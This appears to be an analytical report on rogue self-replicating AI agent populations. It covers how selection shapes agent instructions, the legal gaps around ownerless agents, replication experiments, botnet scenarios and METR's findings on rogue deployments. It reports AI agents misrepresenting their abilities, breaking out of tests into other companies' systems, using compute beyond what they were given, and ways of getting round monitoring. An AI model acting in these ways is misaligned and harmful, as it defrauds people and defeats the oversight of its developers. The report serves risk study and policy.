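If *n* lines of an agent's instructions matter and each has a chance *u* of being damaged in copying, the intact version survives only if *u* stays below roughly ln(σ)/*n*, where σ is how many times as fast intact agents copy themselves as damaged ones. With 500 lines that matter and intact agents copying themselves twice as fast, the limit is about one damaged line in 720. At one in 500, damaged versions appear faster than selection can remove them, and the intact version disappears.

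An agent that copies its files exactly and occasionally edits one line is far below this limit, but one that rewrites all its instructions in its own words for each copy could easily exceed it.

Populations can also evolve to tolerate errors. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) lists "survival of the flattest" among Avida's results. In this effect, slower programs that still work after a mutation outcompete faster but more fragile ones. Among AI agents, it would favor short, simple instructions that still work after rewording.

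Hintze found a similar danger when small models passed on their weights with random changes. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, where each weight had a one in 10,000 chance of changing per copy, most populations died out. He calls this a mutational meltdown, in which a small population accumulates damage faster than selection removes it. Eigen's threshold is a related limit, but it applies even to very large populations.

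Twelve populations at that rate escaped by switching mutation off. Each independently evolved a change that turned the code that caused mutations into a comment, which the computer ignores. Their copies were then perfect, but they could no longer adapt. A rogue population would face the same tradeoff between copying itself reliably and changing enough to keep up with defenders.

### Selection among language-model agents

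In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) observed selection among agents running on a full-size commercial model. Each population had 20 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

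When an agent ran out of money, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents paid a fine for wrong answers in one market and a fee for each token they wrote in the other. In a control group with no payments, the researchers removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

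| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Nobody told the agents the rules, and they had no memory or feedback, so they could not have planned this. The market that charged for tokens did not reward wrong answers either. Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to get these sums right, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" stopped it from doing so.

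The fall in accuracy to 10% is the clearest sign of selection, because accuracy rose somewhat in the control group. This rise suggests that rewriting prompts may by itself produce more careful agents, although with ten runs it could be chance. The same effect may explain part of the rise to 94%. In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

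The agents did not copy themselves, however. The researchers' software removed the bankrupt ones, chose the parents and used Claude to vary the prompts. The study shows that selection can act quickly on instructions once they are being varied and copied, but not whether rogue agents would vary and copy their own.

Other studies show parts of the process. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Each agent adapted individually, but its copies could inherit such instructions. In the simulated world of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents reproduced without being told to and adopted different strategies. The paper suggests that the agents have intrinsic reproductive drives, but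 they may equally have been imitating the many descriptions of such worlds in their training text.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case that evolution will make AI dangerous. The argument of Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, has four steps:

1. AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many different agents, new ones will resemble old ones, and some will spread more than others. An agent doesn't have to copy itself for this, because companies that imitate a successful design also pass on its traits.
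2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Competition pushes companies and armed forces to hand over decisions and relax safety rules. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told not to break it, and will tend to do better.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, meaning behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. This doesn't require any selfish intention. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that produce altruism among animals and people are unlikely to make AIs altruistic towards humans.
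4. The most influential agents will therefore probably be selfish, and if they are more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

Hendrycks is mostly concerned with agents that companies and governments deploy. For those, the second step is the most doubtful, because people decide which agents to keep. In a rogue population nobody makes that decision, so the second step is close to true by definition, and the third step matters most. Agents that spread well will certainly become more common, but how much they would harm people is less clear.

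### Objections and replies

Developers and users also select AI systems, and so far their choices matter far more than any natural selection. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the evolving population, because developers copy, modify, deploy and abandon them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares this to dog breeding and argues in *What Does AI Want?* that today's systems are fully domesticated. A deployed model gains nothing from deceiving people, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

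*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behavior, and tests of behavior can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues also think deception could help a system gain the ability to replicate, moving it from what they call the "breeder" scenario to an "ecosystem" where nobody controls reproduction. They cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments as evidence that this is close, though in the Palisade experiment a person had written the instruction to replicate.

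Boudry agrees that selection in the wild could eventually produce AI systems with drives of their own, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely AI systems are to get into the wild.

Once a rogue population exists, the breeding argument is much weaker but still partly holds. If the agents switch to a better open-weight model every few months, they discard whatever had evolved in the old weights and start again from weights a developer trained. Only their instructions, memories and harnesses would keep evolving.

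Another objection is that an agent with stable goals would protect them. Before starting a copy, it could check for changes by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Hintze's twelve populations show that selection can favor exact copying. An agent could also keep its goals fixed and let only its methods vary, which would avoid most of the disadvantage of never changing.

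This protection probably works against accidental errors. It works less well when the agent changes its model, because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently. It also has to hold in every line of descent, because if a single copy drops the check and its descendants spread faster, they will eventually outnumber those that kept it.

The number of generations is also in dispute. Boudry thinks it would take millions of rounds of selection to produce a real instinct for self-preservation. Agents that copy themselves every ten days would need about 27,000 years for a million generations, and even at one copy an hour they would need more than a century. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be much shorter, with agents modifying their own code up to thousands of times an hour. But it takes a month to find out whether a change helps an agent survive that long, so many changes would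 remain untested.

Large changes may not need many generations, however. In the market that charged for tokens, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced about 49 agents per run, two and a half times the population of 20. Selection can work this fast when it only has to favor behavior the model already has. Language models have learned to imitate deception and self-preservation from human writing, so selection would not have to create these behaviors.

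### Which traits would spread

Reluctance to self-copy would probably disappear first. At the third step of Palisade's chain, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 78% of runs. A variant that never refused, but was otherwise the same, would make about four and a half times as many copies, a far larger advantage than 5% a week. Selection would also favor agents that run on cheap hardware, earn more than they spend and attract little attention. Being likable could help too, since some chatbot personas already spread because users like them.

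Causing spectacular harm would usually put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that wrecks the machine it runs on destroys itself, and one that shuts down a hospital gives police a reason to look for it. Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly, although biologists know of exceptions to the second pattern. Selection would more likely favor harm that makes money and goes unnoticed, such as fraud involving small sums.

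A population that began harmless could therefore become harmful. Suppose the founder was instructed to earn money honestly, and 1% of its descendants have lost that instruction. If dishonest agents grow 5% a week faster, they become the majority after about 94 weeks. If honesty made no difference to growth, the instruction could still decay wherever copying was inexact, as the facts did in Hintze's experiment. Harm could also be a side effect of another trait, as when accuracy collapsed because only tokens cost money.

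Natural selection could also make a dangerous population less dangerous. An agent released with the goal of destroying humanity would spend some of its effort on that goal, while a variant that dropped the goal could put all its effort into copying itself. Defenders would also affect which variants spread, because removing only the agents that caused visible damage would leave the others to multiply.

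## The law when an AI agent has no owner

Removing a rogue agent prevents further harm but doesn't repay the people it has already cheated. They need a court for that, and courts can only give orders to people and organizations.

### Why liability needs a person

In law, software is property. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that nobody can sue a robot, so anyone it injures has to sue its owner. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) says an algorithm also can't own anything or bind anyone to a contract.

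Lawyers therefore look for a person or company with some responsibility for the software. A maker or seller may be liable for a defective product, an operator for running it carelessly, and an owner for failing to control it. The prospect of paying damages gives all of them a reason to be careful. If an agent has no identifiable maker, seller, operator or owner, its victims have nobody to sue.

The law could change. Michalski points out that American courts once treated corporations for many purposes as the property of their owners, and gradually came to treat them as artificial persons. He proposes a new kind of jurisdiction over the machine itself. Even then, someone who won a case against a rogue agent could collect only the money a court could reach.

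### One fraud, four questions

Suppose an unknown person released an agent six years ago. The agent runs an open-weight model on rented servers and has just persuaded a retired teacher to send it $40,000 for an investment that doesn't exist. No court has decided such a case, so this section can only outline the answers, mostly under US law.

**Who can be sued?** The teacher can sue the person who released the agent without knowing their name, because US courts accept suits against a "John Doe". Her lawyers could then demand records from the hosting company and from cryptocurrency exchanges. If those records don't identify the person, her claims against anyone else are weaker. The model's developer published a general-purpose tool and did not run the agent, so she would struggle to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the fraud. The host probably didn't know what its customer was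 doing. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for what customers store unless the host learns that it is illegal and fails to act quickly. Her best remaining claim may be against a host that ignored complaints.

Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent, but they could charge the person who released it. Fraud requires intent, which would be hard to prove if that person told the agent to earn money honestly and it committed fraud only after its instructions decayed. Prosecutors could more easily charge someone who knowingly laundered the agent's money.

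The teacher has a claim to any of the agent's money that she can trace back to her $40,000. The rest might belong to whoever released the agent, but they would have to come forward to claim it. The US government can seize the money without establishing who owns it by using civil forfeiture, in which it sues the property itself and doesn't have to convict anyone.

Seizing the money is harder. If only the agent has the wallet's key, a court judgment doesn't move any coins. Stablecoins are an exception. In 2022 a New York court allowed lawyers for the exchange LCX to serve papers on an unknown thief by sending a token to the thief's wallet, and the issuer Circle froze about $1.3 million in USDC there.

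A hosting company can shut down an ownerless agent by closing its account under the terms of service, without going to court. If the agent has broken into a machine, the machine's owner can delete it. But a stranger who hacked a server to stop the agent would probably be committing a crime, because the server still belongs to someone.

### Companies with no people in them

An agent in control of a company could act through the company's legal identity. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that US law already allows this through the limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, are generally not personally liable for its debts and can run it by almost any rules they write into a private operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

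1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and its hardware to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The software could then own property, sign contracts and sue people through the company.

The main dispute is over the last step. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC, partly because New York's statute defines one as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition can't override other rules in the same statute that provide for periods without members. A model law that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can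 change. Even a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

LoPucki doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes, but accepts a workaround in which two LLCs become each other's only member and the founder leaves both. Bayern also suggests a company with 1,000 scattered members, 990 of whom must agree to any change. A founder could also invent a member. Bayern, Burri and colleagues explore similar arrangements in German, Swiss and UK law in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*.

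LoPucki considers such companies dangerous. He expects them to do best in crime, because nobody can punish software, and they could move to whichever jurisdiction regulates them least. Most US states don't know who controls the companies they register, and in 2018 he saw little chance that Congress would require companies to disclose it. Congress did in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so his concern about anonymity still largely applies.

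Bayern stresses that a state could still sue or dissolve such a company, and banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it. The company might even help the teacher, because she could sue it by name and a court could seize its assets. No court seems to have ruled on a company run this way. A rogue agent might not need one if a human helper registered an ordinary company for it.

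### Rulings on software without a controller

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes many people's cryptocurrency to make payments hard to trace. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 after North Korean hackers had used it. On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled that the contracts nobody can change are not "property" under the sanctions law (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*). The court reasoned that nobody can control these contracts or stop others from using them, according to the law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, which adds that the ruling probably doesn't protect software that somebody still controls.

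Two developers of Tornado Cash have been held criminally liable. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the two more serious charges.

The ruling would probably not protect a rogue agent's server or coins, since the server has an owner and whoever holds the key controls the coins. But the sanctions law at issue covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the Treasury might struggle to use it against an agent with no owner and no nationality.

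Ooki DAO was a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that runs software on a blockchain and makes decisions by a vote of its token holders. Its founders had run a trading platform through an ordinary company and transferred control of the platform to the DAO in 2021. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), alleged that they did so to avoid regulation.

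The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) could sue. The CFTC (2023) announced a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading bans. The court's order also covered companies that provided the DAO's web hosting or domain names.

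The Ooki judgment is a weak precedent for ownerless agents. The DAO never appeared in court, so the judge assumed that the regulator's factual claims were true, although outside groups disputed the legal questions. The DAO also had human voters, whereas an agent acting alone has no members to form an association. Wyoming had already given DAOs formal legal status in 2021 by treating them as LLCs, according to *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* (2023). The Ooki order also applied to the hosting companies, and that part is more useful for dealing with rogue agents.

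### Rules that apply now or soon

The European Union's new product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and victims have to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. This should help people injured by a company's faulty AI system.

The directive would not help the teacher, because it covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses such as hers. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, though a company's open-weight model may not qualify for that exclusion. If no liable company can be found, the directive lets countries compensate victims through a fund but doesn't require them to.

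In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. This would have made cases easier to win, but victims would still have needed someone to sue. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

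California's suit against OpenAI shows how much easier the law is to apply when a company is responsible for the agents. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the state's inquiries, according to The Vanguard USA.

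The case concerns what OpenAI did, so Bonta doesn't have to show that an agent intended anything. Under a California law in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously. Neither the suit nor this law would help if nobody knew who had released the agent.

### Warrants to remove software from private machines

US authorities have several times removed malware from private computers without asking the owners first. A 2016 change to the federal rules on search warrants made this easier. One judge can now approve a remote search of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts if the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers. A judge can also approve a remote search when someone has used technical means to hide a computer's location.

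In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers, but it did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in. Between August 2024 and January 2025, it used nine warrants to delete PlugX, malware that US prosecutors attribute to hackers backed by China, from about 4,258 American computers. One version of PlugX spread by itself on USB drives, and its operators had apparently abandoned the server that controlled it.

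PlugX is therefore a good precedent for removing a program that nobody is directing. A judge could probably approve similar warrants against AI agents on hacked machines, because investigators don't need a named suspect. They would still need probable cause to believe that a crime occurred, and the relevant statute applies to people who damage computers. If the person who released the agent never intended a break-in, a judge would have to decide whether a crime had occurred.

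The rule fits rented servers less well, since an agent that pays for its server hasn't damaged it. If the server is in the United States, investigators could serve an ordinary warrant on the hosting company. For servers abroad, they would need help from foreign governments.

The technical problem may be greater than the legal one. In both operations, the FBI sent commands that the malicious software was built to accept, but an AI agent might not accept such commands. Investigators would then have to hack into the machines. They could also delete the wrong files, because a machine's owner might be using the same open-weight model lawfully.

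### Proposals for new laws

Besides making agents identifiable, lawmakers could require anyone who launches one to register it. Much as a car stays in its keeper's name, the registered person could stay liable for the agent until someone else took it over, even if they forgot about it. The main objection is that anyone releasing an agent anonymously would ignore the rule.

Another proposal would go beyond identity checks and require hosting companies to shut down rogue agents when someone reports them. This could work in the teacher's case even if nobody identified the person who released the agent, and a host that ignored her report could be made to compensate her. The main objection is that hosts, to avoid liability, might inspect customers' private work or turn away small customers.

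Strict liability for release would make the person who released an agent pay for its harm even if they had been careful, as the law already does with people who keep dangerous wild animals. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for harm from advanced AI, along with extra damages to discourage companies from risking more harm than they could afford to pay for. Victims would still need to find someone with enough money to pay. Extending liability to companies that publish model weights would often solve that problem, but it would make them pay for strangers' crimes and could end much open publication.

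The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving some AI systems basic legal rights. They argue that an AI without rights and the humans who might shut it down each have a reason to strike first, because neither can rely on the other's promises. If the AI could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued, both sides could gain more from continued trade than from conflict. An agent with lawful income would also risk losing that income in a conflict.

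The main objection in the case of rogue agents is that these rights would be hard to enforce against software that can copy itself. An agent that owed the teacher $40,000 could transfer its money to a copy, leaving her with a claim against an agent that had none. It could also spend money it legally owned on more copies.

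## Nuisance or catastrophe, and how this threat compares with others

A rogue population that survived could become a background nuisance, a lasting criminal force or a threat to society. As a nuisance, it would run on neglected machines, as Conficker did, and would use some of its victims' electricity and steal some of their passwords. As a criminal force, it would earn enough from fraud and extortion to replace the copies it lost, and banks, hospitals and police would have to keep spending money on it. To threaten society, it would need so much compute, or control over so many essential systems, that governments could not contain it by ordinary means.

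| Outcome | Compute | Ability compared with defenders | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | up to a few thousand home machines | beats only neglected machines | little or none |
| Criminal force | thousands of rented GPUs, or tens of thousands of home machines | beats ordinary companies often enough to pay its costs | copies share logins, money and warnings |
| Threat to society | close to a leading AI developer's | matches the best defenders, at least for a while | many attacks at once, to a plan |

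Agents would mainly need more skill to go from a nuisance to a criminal force. They could then buy the compute, since an income equal to 5% of reported losses from business email compromise would pay for about 7,000 agents on rented A100s. But they would have to get past maintained networks and attentive bank staff, and keep doing so after both had adjusted. Sharing stolen logins and warnings with each other would help.

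Agents would need far more hardware to threaten society. An RTX 4090 gaming card does roughly a third as much arithmetic as an H100. If agents held 1,500 gaming PCs, the top of the earlier estimate, they would have the equivalent of about 500 H100s, or 0.5% of a 100,000-H100 cluster, a size that leading developers had reached by 2024.

However, one to three million gaming PCs may have a suitable card. If agents controlled a tenth of them, they would have the raw computing power of roughly 33,000 to 100,000 H100s. Home connections are too slow to train a leading model across these PCs, but the machines could run at least 100,000 agents at once. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether agents can take over one in two thousand of these PCs or one in ten.

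Coordinating them would be another problem. The July agents used a message board inside OpenAI's network, but agents in people's homes would have to communicate over the public internet, where defenders could pose as copies.

A small population could also be catastrophic if its model could do something extremely dangerous by itself, such as designing a biological weapon. But anyone else with the model could use it the same way, so most of that danger would come from the model being available.

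### The case for alarm

*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, asks the AI industry to slow down and commits Anthropic to the first of three steps. Amodei took the July attack as his example and considered what a more capable swarm could do. He thought that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

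He introduced this claim with the words "it is my worry that", according to the full quotation in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. Some later articles left those words out, which makes the claim sound like a forecast. The damage he fears would be at least 20 times that of NotPetya, the malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, which cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate.

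Amodei's scenario doesn't require a rogue population. A swarm running on its developer's servers could plant ordinary malicious programs on millions of machines, much as the July agents did at Hugging Face. If the developer then switched off the swarm, the programs would remain with nobody directing them, and most of the harm would probably already have happened. A botnet that kept adapting after the shutdown would need agents running somewhere the developer couldn't reach.

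On 12 October Anthropic described experiments on how AI models could replicate themselves. In one, researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a small Google model, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the tasks replication requires but could not reliably complete the whole process, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete it, in simplified tests with some security measures removed. Anthropic projects that small models could do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

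The largest recent botnet, BadBox 2.0, consists mostly of TV boxes like these. One box can't run a capable model, but if 15 can share one, the botnet's ten million devices could in principle run about 670,000 copies. No real population would get near that number. Under the earlier assumptions about home connections, an action of 500 tokens would take at least six minutes, and all 15 boxes would be online together less than half the time.

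Anthropic expects such a worm to need days for parts of the replication process. But slowness offers little protection on machines that nobody maintains, such as cheap TV boxes. If a group of boxes took ten days to make another group and lasted a year, its reproduction number would be about 36. The population would double roughly every week and reach a thousand groups in about ten weeks. Security firms might well notice it by then, but they would still have to persuade the boxes' owners to act.

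These figures assume a small model that can replicate reliably, which Anthropic has not shown. The models that succeeded were much larger than the one on the TV boxes. According to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "vendor exaggeration" in the post. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is. Her view fits the evidence better than the projection or Martin's dismissal, because the projection extrapolates from a trend and the test network was deliberately easy.

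People in AI safety had worried about this threat for years. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that the field was neglecting it and should make a nonproliferation treaty one of its main proposals. He considered open-weight models a severe danger and thought the world was approaching a point of no return.

He is right that releasing a capable open-weight model is irreversible. But a population can last for years without being catastrophic, as Conficker did.

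### The case against

Many security experts reject the idea that AI could take over the whole internet. Columbia computer scientist Vishal Misra points out in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet consists of many networks whose equipment runs different operating systems, with "no central switch to flip". This diversity protects less against agents that, like the Toronto worm, devise an attack for each machine.

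An attacker could also do great damage without taking over most of the internet. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks, although by Microsoft's estimate it crashed fewer than 1% of Windows computers. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel says in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact.

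The need for compute is a stronger objection. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost little to run, while an AI swarm needs a model. A company can cut off access to a commercial model, and attackers who use an open-weight one have to pay for compute. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Agents on stolen machines wouldn't have to pay for compute, but they would still be limited by the shortage of GPUs.

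Critics in the discussion of Segerie's post went further, arguing that rogue agents would have to earn money, stay hidden and recover from losses while also improving as fast as the leading developers, with far less compute. Some premises of this argument are stronger than others.

Rogue agents that rely on open weights currently run weaker models than the leading ones, but agents with a stolen leading model would not. The difference matters only where defenders use better models, which few households do.

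A rogue AI population would certainly have less hardware than all its opponents combined, but it wouldn't face them all at once. A small company under attack has only its own defenses and whatever its security supplier provides.

A rogue AI population would have to keep improving itself only if it were trying to overtake the leading developers, or if companies stopped publishing strong models. Otherwise, a nuisance or criminal population could install each new open-weight model as it appeared, without training its own. It would stay some months behind the leading developers.

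**A model able to defeat governments using hijacked PCs would first be dangerous inside the company that developed it.** An equally capable model would presumably have existed earlier at a leading company, with far more compute and access to the systems used to build its successors. The company's data center is therefore a more urgent concern than the hijacked PCs.

This last argument is persuasive about the most extreme outcome, but it has gaps. A model might behave well at its developer and become dangerous only after someone stole and retrained it. The developer could also control it with monitoring that nobody outside would provide. And the argument does not rule out a damaging criminal population, which would not need to be able to defeat governments.

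### Compared with rogue deployments

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March, assessed whether agents could start and sustain rogue deployments inside AI developers. It drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

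Companies train agents to finish tasks within compute limits, so finding more compute can help an agent succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use GPT-3.5 through an account that turned out to have no credit, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

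A rogue deployment could start with about as much compute as the employee whose permissions the agent was using. At Anthropic, a monitoring gap could have let an agent use enough compute to run roughly one copy of a leading model. Taking the model's weights would have been harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI require a second person to approve access to them.

The agents were also poor strategists. A METR researcher collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways of getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models could hardly tell them apart. When given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make money, Opus 4.7 earned nothing in any of four runs.

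Those weaknesses would matter outside a company too, since a rogue population would need to earn money, plan and avoid attention. But agents inside a developer can use the best models and enormous amounts of compute, and might tamper with the training of the next model, though one organization owns every machine they run on. Agents outside have worse models and hardware, but nobody can shut all of them down.

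The July attack fits METR's finding, since the agents lost their access once OpenAI's staff investigated. A highly capable system looks more dangerous on the inside route, because it could reach the compute that an outside population would struggle to assemble. Today's agents would probably last longer as an outside population on neglected machines.

### Compared with human misuse

People who deliberately use AI for crime have already caused harm, while no rogue population is known to exist. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tried to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

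Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers further misuse of its models, from December 2025 to August 2026, and rates it by how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth. It concludes that AI's help throughout an intrusion matters more than its ability to write new exploits. Sabin reports that, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, some attackers switched to open-weight models when Claude's safeguards hindered them. A rogue agent would be likely to use open-weight models too.

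Humans can also choose the best model available for each job and wait for a good opportunity. Researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. The worm itself didn't need a model to spread, so a copy could run on an ordinary phone.

Misuse is therefore the larger threat at present, and it will probably stay ahead as models improve. Amodei gave a similar order in June 2026, when he wrote that cyber risks had arrived, biological risks might soon follow and serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. People could also profit from any agent that can earn money without an owner, so they have a strong reason to use it first. One commenter on Segerie's post imagined a company that sells AI services, rents ever more compute and lets its agents learn whatever earns the most.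 Those agents would not be rogue, but they would be acquiring many of the abilities that a rogue population needs.

A rogue population would be worse than human criminals in some ways, because arresting people would not stop it, it would not have to divide its time between victims, and it might never decide that it had made enough money.

### How company policies changed

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards and made it part of a checkpoint for autonomous abilities in general. A model that reached the checkpoint would get more testing, and the company would speed up its work on safeguards. Anthropic presented the 2024 revision as a more flexible way to manage risk. It dropped replication from its thresholds in February 2026.

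In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to its research category, which was for abilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet all its criteria for close tracking. To meet them, the harm an ability could cause had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The February 2026 risk report by Liu and colleagues still gave self-replication its own section among the main dangers.

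Both changes were defensible in 2024 and early 2025. Agents were failing at much simpler tasks, and a replicating agent would probably need hacking skills that the companies' other thresholds already covered.

The experiments by Palisade and the Toronto group weaken that case more than the incidents of 2026 do. In those incidents, agents broke out of tests and into other companies, but none set up a working copy of itself outside its developer's systems. The experiments showed that researchers can measure replication, which undercuts any claim that it is too vague to track. Palisade's results also suggest that a threshold for hacking isn't an adequate substitute, because system administration accounted for most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. A model could stay below a hacking threshold and still spread among machines with easily exploited flaws.

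Anthropic projected in October that small models would be able to replicate within months, so it seems odd that the policy it adopted in February has no threshold for that ability.

Some measures announced since July concern supervision. OpenAI built Control Room, and Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate the incidents in its own cyber tests. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees. These measures should make it easier to find out what agents did, but neither sets a level of replicating ability at which a company must hold back a model.

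### A refuge or a warning sign

A weak population could still matter by helping a stronger system. If a leading model escaped, it might find hijacked machines, stolen logins and cryptocurrency that earlier agents had collected, much as the agents of 19 July used keys that others had left behind. The hijacked machines would run it poorly, though, since 1,500 gaming PCs could hold only about 60 very slow copies of a trillion-parameter model. Those copies might still keep the model running until it found better hardware.

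A rogue population could also make it harder to slow AI development. If governments agreed to a pause, inspectors could find lawful projects through their staff and buildings, but they would have a harder time finding agents trying to improve themselves on hijacked machines. With so little compute, the agents might take years to catch up, so this matters most if the pause is long.

Some critics of Segerie's post saw replication mainly as a sign of other abilities. According to one of them, a researcher who had helped introduce the idea regretted that people had come to treat it as a threat in its own right. On this view, the ability to replicate matters because an agent that has it is probably also good at hacking, planning and earning money.

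The Indian Express reports that Anthropic likewise calls slow replicators a "bellwether" for faster ones that can break into better-protected machines or steal access to commercial models. But a thief who released a leading company's model would skip the slow stage, so the absence of slow replicators would not be reassuring.

Officials could also mistake ordinary failures for the warning. After outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. He also said he was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The explanations so far are a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network-capacity problem at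 Microsoft. To confirm a real case, investigators would need more specific evidence, such as a hacked machine that still held a copy of the agent's files.
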